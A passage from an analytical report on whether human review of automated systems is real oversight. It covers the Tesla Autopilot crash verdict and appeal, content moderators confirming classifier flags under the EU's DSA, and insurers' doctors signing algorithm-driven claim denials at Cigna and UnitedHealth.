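Autopilot is Tesla's set of driver-assistance features. The main two are a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is Level 2 on the automation scale of the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the system at all times and remains responsible for steering, braking and watching the road.

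Tesla tells its customers this repeatedly. The driver has to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked. Each time the driver engages it, the car displays a message to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual warns that Autosteer is only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver".

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly for his 100-mile drive home from Boca Raton to Key Largo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened on 25 April 2019 and notes which facts the two sides disputed.

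McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane rural road, where the software limited the car to 45 mph. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, giving only a visual alert. The Tesla went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her companion Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

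McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let them argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. She also let them seek punitive damages. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

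According to the legal study site Quimbee, the plaintiffs' experts alleged three design defects, the first in the driver-monitoring system. McGee's record was useful evidence on this point. Autopilot warns a driver who seems inattentive. After enough warnings, the driver gets what Tesla calls a "strikeout" and loses the feature. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He found he could often get Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and he was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

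The plaintiffs also pointed out that Tesla let drivers engage Autopilot on roads where it told them not to in its own manual. By contrast, nobody could switch on Uber's test system outside a mapped route.

The message in Tesla's marketing had differed from the one in its manual. Tesla said in one commercial, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." It also said the car was driving itself, although it had staged parts of the film and a car had crashed during filming. Taken literally, the first line describes a moral crumple zone, but it is weak evidence that Tesla wanted somebody to blame, since "legal reasons" may simply mean that the law required a driver. There is also no evidence that McGee saw the commercial. He said his beliefs about Autopilot came from the car and probably from online videos, including one in which Tesla's drivers took their hands off the wheel.

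It is hard to tell what the driver believed. He testified that he knew the car did not drive itself and would not stop at signs or traffic lights, and that he thought it would stop for a parked car. The two beliefs are compatible, and the second is dangerous because it gives a driver a reason to think that looking away for a few seconds won't matter much.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using it. Blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One expert had never firmly concluded that the automatic emergency brakes should have triggered, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled them.

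### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

The compensatory sums cover only Tesla's 33% share, so the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed only that share, and a private motorist would have been responsible for the other two-thirds. With them, Tesla owes about $243 million, almost twice the value of the harm. Most of the financial pressure on Tesla therefore comes from the punitive damages, which its supporters have also attacked most directly.

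Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, far less than the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), while McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to set the verdict aside. She said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states have backed Tesla. They want the court to overturn the judgment or, if it upholds Tesla's liability, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that would be about $128 million. Tesla would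 then owe about $170 million in all, which is still more than the compensatory damages for the whole harm.

The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In its latest filing, reported on 9 November, Tesla repeated its position that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided at that point, so neither the split of fault nor the damages are final.

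### Is a warned driver who looks away simply at fault?

Carmakers and their allies oppose the verdict against Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A manufacturers' trade association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

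The facts about McGee give this argument considerable support. He knew that driving safely was his job, and both sides agreed that if he had done so, he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver of an ordinary car who ran a stop sign while looking for a phone would get no sympathy. It isn't obvious why McGee should be less at fault because his car was steering.

Three of the four conditions for a real review also favour the carmakers:

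- **Time.** McGee had about 11 seconds in which to see the junction and stop. The Uber driver had much less, two to four seconds, and the warning from her car came far too late to help.
- **Authority to refuse.** Both drivers could override the system at once by braking, and the Uber driver could also do it by steering.
- **No penalty for refusing.** McGee had nothing to lose by braking. The Uber driver had to report takeovers to her supervisor, but nothing suggests that Uber punished drivers for them.

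Both drivers could have seen the danger through the windscreen, but neither could see what the system was about to do. McGee's car gave no warning, though it had detected the Tahoe. The Uber driver's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead. Uber also expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An attentive driver would have had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself. Once out of the bend before the crash site, she would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking at full force.

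So the carmakers are largely right about what a driver can do while watching the road, but their case is weaker on whether drivers will keep watching. The NTSB, summing up the research, says that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The four conditions do not cover this, though *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* includes self-control among the things an overseer needs. A warning tells drivers to pay attention, but it doesn't make it easier to do so through hours in which nothing happens.

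Carmakers had reason to know this well before the Key Largo crash. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were the probable cause of a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. It recommended that six makers of Level 2 cars find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. It reached a similar finding about a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

The Chamber's worry about non-standard features is reasonable in general, because makers can't know in advance what the law requires if a jury can call a car defective for lacking the newest sensor. The worry is less convincing in McGee's case, because his car already had a monitoring system, which had flagged him 23 times. Tesla could have acted on its own records, for example by locking him out for a week after his fifth strikeout. McGee also knew about the strikeouts and kept finding ways around them. That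 is a good reason to divide the fault between them, although the facts don't make 67% and 33% the only fair division.

The rule that carmakers are asking for would also weaken their incentive to fix the problem. If a warned driver who looks away always bears all the fault, the carmaker has no liability for a crash like this, and better monitoring would only add expense and annoy customers. Even under the present rules, Tesla seldom faces a jury over such crashes. Fortune notes that courts often dismiss these suits or the parties settle them, so a single large verdict is weak evidence of what Tesla usually pays.

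Uber took the problem seriously after the Tempe crash and had made large changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the system brake to soften a collision as well as to avoid one. It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time, with no help from the driver.

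## Content moderation: human review of automated flags

Social media companies use software to flag posts that may break their rules, and they pay people to review some of the flagged posts. A moderator who wrongly confirms a flag can cause a user to lose their account or face a police investigation. The user almost never learns who the moderator was, so it is hard to tell whether moderators take the blame for the software's mistakes.

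### From flag to decision

In a typical moderation queue, a *classifier* (software trained on earlier decisions) scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes the clearest cases automatically and sends others to human moderators. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta ranks these posts by how severe the violation would be, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading. The moderator, who often works for an outsourcing firm and usually has a quota to meet, confirms the violation or clears the post. Supervisors check a sample of these decisions for accuracy. The decisions also become training data, so a moderator who confirms a wrong flag may train the classifier to repeat the mistake.

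Some queues show the moderator the software's verdict and others hide it. Hiding it has a limited effect, because moderators reviewing flagged posts still know the posts were flagged.

Moderators don't always agree. In a speech to parliament in May 2023, a Pakistani politician called for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged a video of the speech 45 times, and two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules on incitement. Meta's policy experts then decided to leave it up. The company's Oversight Board, a semi-independent appeals body, agreed with them, but very few posts get this much attention.

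Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000. They describe moderators as overworked and closely watched, with rigid workflows and quotas that prevent nuanced review of posts. They don't give figures for the quotas, which matters because a few seconds may be enough to recognise a picture but not to read the conversation around it.

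### How often do reviewers correct the software?

In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's software matched files from 75 accounts to known child abuse material, but human reviewers confirmed only 31 of the cases (41%), according to the digital rights group EFF, which opposes this kind of scanning. The reviewers rejected most of the flags in a field where wrongly clearing an image is a terrible mistake. We can't tell from these figures what share of the software's errors they caught, because nobody independently established which of the 75 matches were wrong.

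The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Moderators do similar work, so they may let wrong flags stand for the same reasons. If confirming a flag takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the form alone probably raises the agreement rate.

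People who know the work seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task, or experts on an unfamiliar task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their real job. Moderators fall somewhere between these groups, because they know the rules and are scored on accuracy but, like crowd workers, have a strong reason to be quick.

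Platforms are now trying language models for some of this work. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that in one test the latest models beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta ran this test itself, on a narrow task where the right answer is fairly easy to establish.

Hate speech is harder to flag accurately. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested AI detection models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from late 2025, on tweets in several languages. Fully automated moderation either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate, on average 38% were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. A reviewer given that list would have to reject almost four flags in ten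 for this reason alone. Newer models may well do better.

The same study simulated human review of AI flags and found that platforms' reported moderation staff was too small to substantially reduce exposure to hate. With enough reviewers, AI-guided review could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets and cost less than the maximum regulatory fines. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well reviewers work, so it can't show how many wrong flags they would catch.

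Moderators can instead decide beforehand where to trust the software. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they pick out the kinds of post on which a model is reliable, such as those containing a particular word. The model acts only on these, and the rest go to a person or another model. This is a form of bounded design, and it replaces thousands of hurried decisions with one that moderators have time to think about.

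### The accuracy figures that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. *Precision* is the share of the software's flags that were right, and *recall* is the share of violations that the software found. Five sets of figures show how widely the results vary:

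| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's software was apparently 98.9% accurate while missing almost every violation. Violations are rare, so software that finds almost none of them and seldom flags anything else has an error rate about equal to the share of posts that break the rules, here about 1.1%. Like a high approval rate, high accuracy therefore doesn't show that rare problems are being caught.

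TikTok's recall figure is doubtful for a different reason. TikTok gave its recall as 93.8%, and Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with exactly that share of all violating content without human review in the same half-year. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that neither software nor people found. TikTok also claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 in *Digital Services Act* (2025), but 91.8% for the second half, when the new format came in. A new definition seems a more likely explanation than a sudden decline.

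Meta also publishes an error rate that depends heavily on its denominator. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That rate could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces of content. Meta added that false positives had since more than doubled.

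All these figures describe the software or the whole system. Nobody can use them to work out how often reviewers agree with a flag or how often they reject a wrong one.

Public records don't make clear when a person was involved. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to an EU database, including whether they used automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported using no automation for practically all its decisions, which they call implausible because X made those decisions on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025) found highly uniform processing times on TikTok and X, which suggest that the platforms automate many decisions without labelling them as automated.

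### Why a reversal rate is not a catch rate

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' reports that the share was higher in the second half of 2025, at 39.1%. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

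A reversal rate of 30% or 40% can differ widely from moderators' error rate, because it covers only the decisions that users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 60 removals, including 50 of the wrongful ones, and the platform reverses 30 of those 50. The reversal rate is 50%, but the original error rate was 10%, and appeals corrected only 30% of the errors.

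A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because a platform would reverse nothing if it made no mistakes or if its staff rejected every complaint unread. YouTube's low rate might reflect careful moderation, weak complaints or reviewers' reluctance to overturn decisions. Maynard also counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could reflect abuse by users but could also discourage people with valid complaints.

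Reversals also don't measure how many wrong flags the original reviewers caught. When a moderator rejects a wrong flag, the post stays up and its author has nothing to appeal, so the appeal figures leave out that success. They include a moderator's mistakes only if someone complains. Many of the reversed decisions never had a human reviewer.

Complaints that a platform left something up can have quite different outcomes. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission from the MEP Arimont (2026), cites HateAid's finding that 24% of complaints about negative decisions on reported illegal content succeeded in 2024, and only 7.2% in 2025.

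Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025 concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Maynard finds 85.5% for the second half across all very large platforms. But only 7,770 disputes reached a decision in that half-year, compared with 45.3 million internal complaints, and people who persist this far may have unusually strong cases. Still, the appeal figures show that a second look often changes the result, so review on these platforms is not always a formality.

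### What Article 20(6) requires

The DSA lets platforms remove posts without human involvement, but Article 20(6) requires them to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by software. The article doesn't specify how long staff must spend on a complaint or what they must look at.

Griffin and Stallman argue that a person does not have to read every complaint. They point out that "supervision" can mean overseeing a system, and that a recital explaining the law describes complaint systems, rather than individual complaints, as "subject to human review". They propose that experts examine representative samples of decisions, find out what triggers the software and correct it. Users would normally be entitled to talk to a person only about the most serious decisions, such as closing an account.

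Their reading fits the word "supervision" better than it fits the rest of the sentence. If software rejects a complaint and an expert looks at a sample a month later, the platform seems to have decided that complaint "solely" by automated means. Having a qualified person read the complaint, with the power to reverse the decision, would be the safer way to comply.

They also argue that reviewing every contested decision is impractical, and that heavier workloads would lead to more rubber-stamping. Later figures make the first objection look weaker. Spending one minute on each of the 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025 would take about 755,000 hours, or some 730 people working full-time for six months. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,600 people, far fewer than the number of moderators at Facebook alone. The real number would be higher because complaints come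 in many languages and reviewers need breaks. The objection about rubber-stamping still holds, because a reviewer who has one minute with a picture and a rulebook may add nothing to the software's verdict.

The Commission has not settled the matter. In January 2026, Arimont asked how it enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied in writing the following month that the Commission was closely monitoring how platforms handle user reports and redress, and pointed to its proceedings against Meta and X, according to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026). The DSA also requires independent audits. KPMG's comparison of the second round lists Article 20 among the articles with the most negative audit opinions, though that article covers much more than human review.

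### The father Google reported to the police

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photos to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, so his wife texted some of the photos to her own phone to upload to the clinic. His Android phone also backed the photos up to Google's servers. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) tells his story and identifies him only as Mark.

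Mark's pictures were flagged by a Google classifier from 2018 that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued. Google's older method matches files against known abuse images, so it could not have recognised a new photo. A moderator checks whether a flagged image meets the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. If it does, Google locks the account, searches it for more such material and, as US law requires, reports the user to a national clearinghouse.

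Human reviewers did look at Mark's photos. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told the Times that they had not detected a rash or redness, and that Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photos.

Mark appealed within days and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. He had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number too and couldn't receive security codes for other accounts. The police searched his Google data within a week of the photos, though he learned of this only in December. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, and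 Google still refused.

Cassio, a father in Houston, went through almost the same thing a day later, after taking photos at a paediatrician's request. A detective cleared him quickly after seeing his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either.

The detective had the messages that explained the photos. Nothing in the Times's account suggests that the moderators saw anything comparable when they confirmed the flags. Information was the most clearly missing of the four conditions for a real review, and more time with the same picture might not have helped. The reporter, who saw Mark's photos, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

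This explains the original decision better than the later refusals, when Google had Mark's explanation and then the police report. By then, Google had also searched the account and found another reason to refuse, a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video or view it, but thought it was probably a private family moment with his wife. Google stood by its decisions on both fathers.

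Nobody outside Google knows how common such cases are. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google says it suspended about 270,000 accounts in one half-year and calls its false positive rate "incredibly low" for matches to known images. If one in 1,000 of those suspensions were wrong, that would be about 270 wrongful suspensions in six months.

### Who takes the blame?

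Mark and Cassio suffered the consequences of Google's mistake, but they don't fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone because they were the people the system judged, not its operators.

The moderators also fit the idea of a moral crumple zone poorly. The public never learned their names, and the Times reports no discipline against them. Lilley cited what they had seen to defend the decision. EFF wrote that Google's employees and software had failed, but it held the company responsible for both.

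Inside a company, moderators could still be blamed through quality scores and dismissals. But their scores drop only for what a supervisor counts as an error, and a supervisor with the same photo and rulebook might well have marked the decision on Mark's account as correct. Moderators would have much more to fear from clearing a real abuse image, which gives them a reason to confirm doubtful flags.

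Outsourcing could also shift some of the cost to the firm that employs the moderators, because a platform can write accuracy targets and penalties into the contract. But a moderator in the EU is still an unlikely liability sink. Article 20(6) leaves the duty with the platform, whoever employs the staff, and the Commission's proceedings are against Meta and X. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Griffin and Stallman similarly say that platforms hardly need human reviewers for the sake of accountability, because the DSA already regulates the platforms' own liability.

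Because of human review, Google could also tell its critics that trained people had looked at the photos, which is a stronger defence than a classifier's score. The review probably also made the mistake harder to undo, since anyone handling the appeals had to overrule colleagues as well as software.

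## Health insurers: doctors who sign algorithm-assisted denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, are now defending class actions over how they carried out that review. The Cigna suit concerns doctors who signed denials in bulk, and the UnitedHealth suit concerns software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care.

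### From claim to denial

A claim includes a code for the patient's diagnosis and another for the test or treatment. Software can reject it for an administrative reason, such as a wrong code. In a medical denial, the insurer states that the treatment was not *medically necessary*, and whether that is true depends on the patient.

Typically a nurse screens the claim, and then a *medical director*, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides. The newsroom ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reports that regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise. Former executives said processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay for a minor test than to refuse it.

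Software can make refusing claims much less work. It batches the claims that fail a rule, and the doctor only has to sign.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, created it with his team. When a claim is for a test or procedure that isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial and a medical director signs the denial. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

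According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, or about 3,000 per working day. Another handled more than 80,000 in the same period, and a third denied more than 63,000 in two months.

The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and, according to former employees, didn't see any patient records. Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. The doctors therefore lacked information and time, two of the four conditions for a real review. The available records don't show how many claims passed through the system or how many it approved, so we can't calculate a catch rate or even an approval rate.

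Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. In its answer to the later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

Some of this is fair. PxDx compares codes with a list, which is far from what most people now mean by AI, and the same list can speed up payment of the claims that match it. But a 2014 company presentation shows that saving money was also a purpose. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it.

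That is a saving of about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved. Cigna therefore had a financial reason to keep the reviews cursory. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Cigna also wanted a doctor to blame.

Opening the file would not always have helped the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor did refer to his records but reasoned badly, upholding the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

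Few patients go that far. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second case involves much larger bills. The US government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people through Medicare Advantage plans. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying.

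nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The industry-critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* tells the story of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

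The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its doctors' judgement. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target worked as described, staff had little freedom to depart from the prediction, whatever they found in a patient's records.

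UnitedHealth says the suit's premise is faulty and that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later. Both sides could be partly right, because a doctor may sign every denial while the prediction, backed by a target, largely determines the date coverage ends.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's other changes.

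### What the "90% error rate" shows

News stories and social media posts often say nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the complaint, which says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Like the reversal rates on social media, this reversal rate covers only the decisions that people appealed, which are a tiny share of denials. At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%.

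The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) gives better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's agreement to pay before care begins. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all the denials, and some of the denials that nobody appealed may also have been wrong.

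NaviHealth handled half of the requests. HHS OIG reported that naviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%.

These figures still don't measure nH Predict's error rate, because they cover admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about when the insurer stops paying. An appeal may also bring new documents, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the information they had. But insurers reversed their own side's decisions in almost every appeal, which is hard to reconcile with careful initial review.

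### Where the lawsuits stand

Neither case has reached trial. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its *fiduciary duty*, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interest (MLex, *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI*, 2025). He dismissed their claim for wrongful denial of benefits because they had not pointed to specific plan terms that entitled them to payment (Thomson Reuters, *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*).

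Patients may also struggle to prove that the system handled their claims. Drozd found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge PxDx after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of three million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

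In the UnitedHealth case, federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state claims. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, on its internal AI review board, and on the pay and evaluation of the staff who recommend care, but not the source code. These documents could show whether doctors were free to disagree with the prediction, which reversal rates can't show.

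The two sides also dispute damages. The plaintiffs want to recover the extra premiums that members paid for a review they allegedly didn't get, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). This would put a price on the doctor's review itself, and UnitedHealth could owe money even to members who never had a claim denied. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied in August 2026 that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek approval of a class and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

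### The laws passed in response

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software that assists may not rely solely on data about a group of patients.

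SB 1120 therefore requires more than a qualified signer. PxDx, as former employees described it, would break the law because nobody opened the file. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would not help it much, because the Act also covers any "other software tool". An insurer may still let software approve claims without a doctor. This is a kind of bounded design, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient with a bill.

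The Act is weaker on the other conditions. It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't stop an insurer from ranking its doctors by speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

Other states followed in 2025 with rules of varying strength:

- **Arizona.** HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This comes closest to demanding real authority.
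- **Texas.** SB 815 bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly" and lets the insurance commissioner audit their use. It is unclear whether software that selects claims for a doctor to deny has partly made the decision.
- **Nebraska.** LB 77 says only that an AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial. An insurer could argue that a quick signature satisfies it.

State laws also leave large gaps. They generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. They also generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 could not have helped Lokken.

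Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and to have a doctor or other suitable professional with relevant expertise review medical denials. Guidance from February 2024 adds that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for nursing care.

The inspector general's figures are from June 2024, five months after this rule took effect, so they are a rough test of it. Insurers already had to look at individual records, yet they reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. Without comparable figures from before 2024, we can't tell whether the rule improved anything, but it did not solve the problem. These figures and Cigna's from 2022 are too old to test the state laws.

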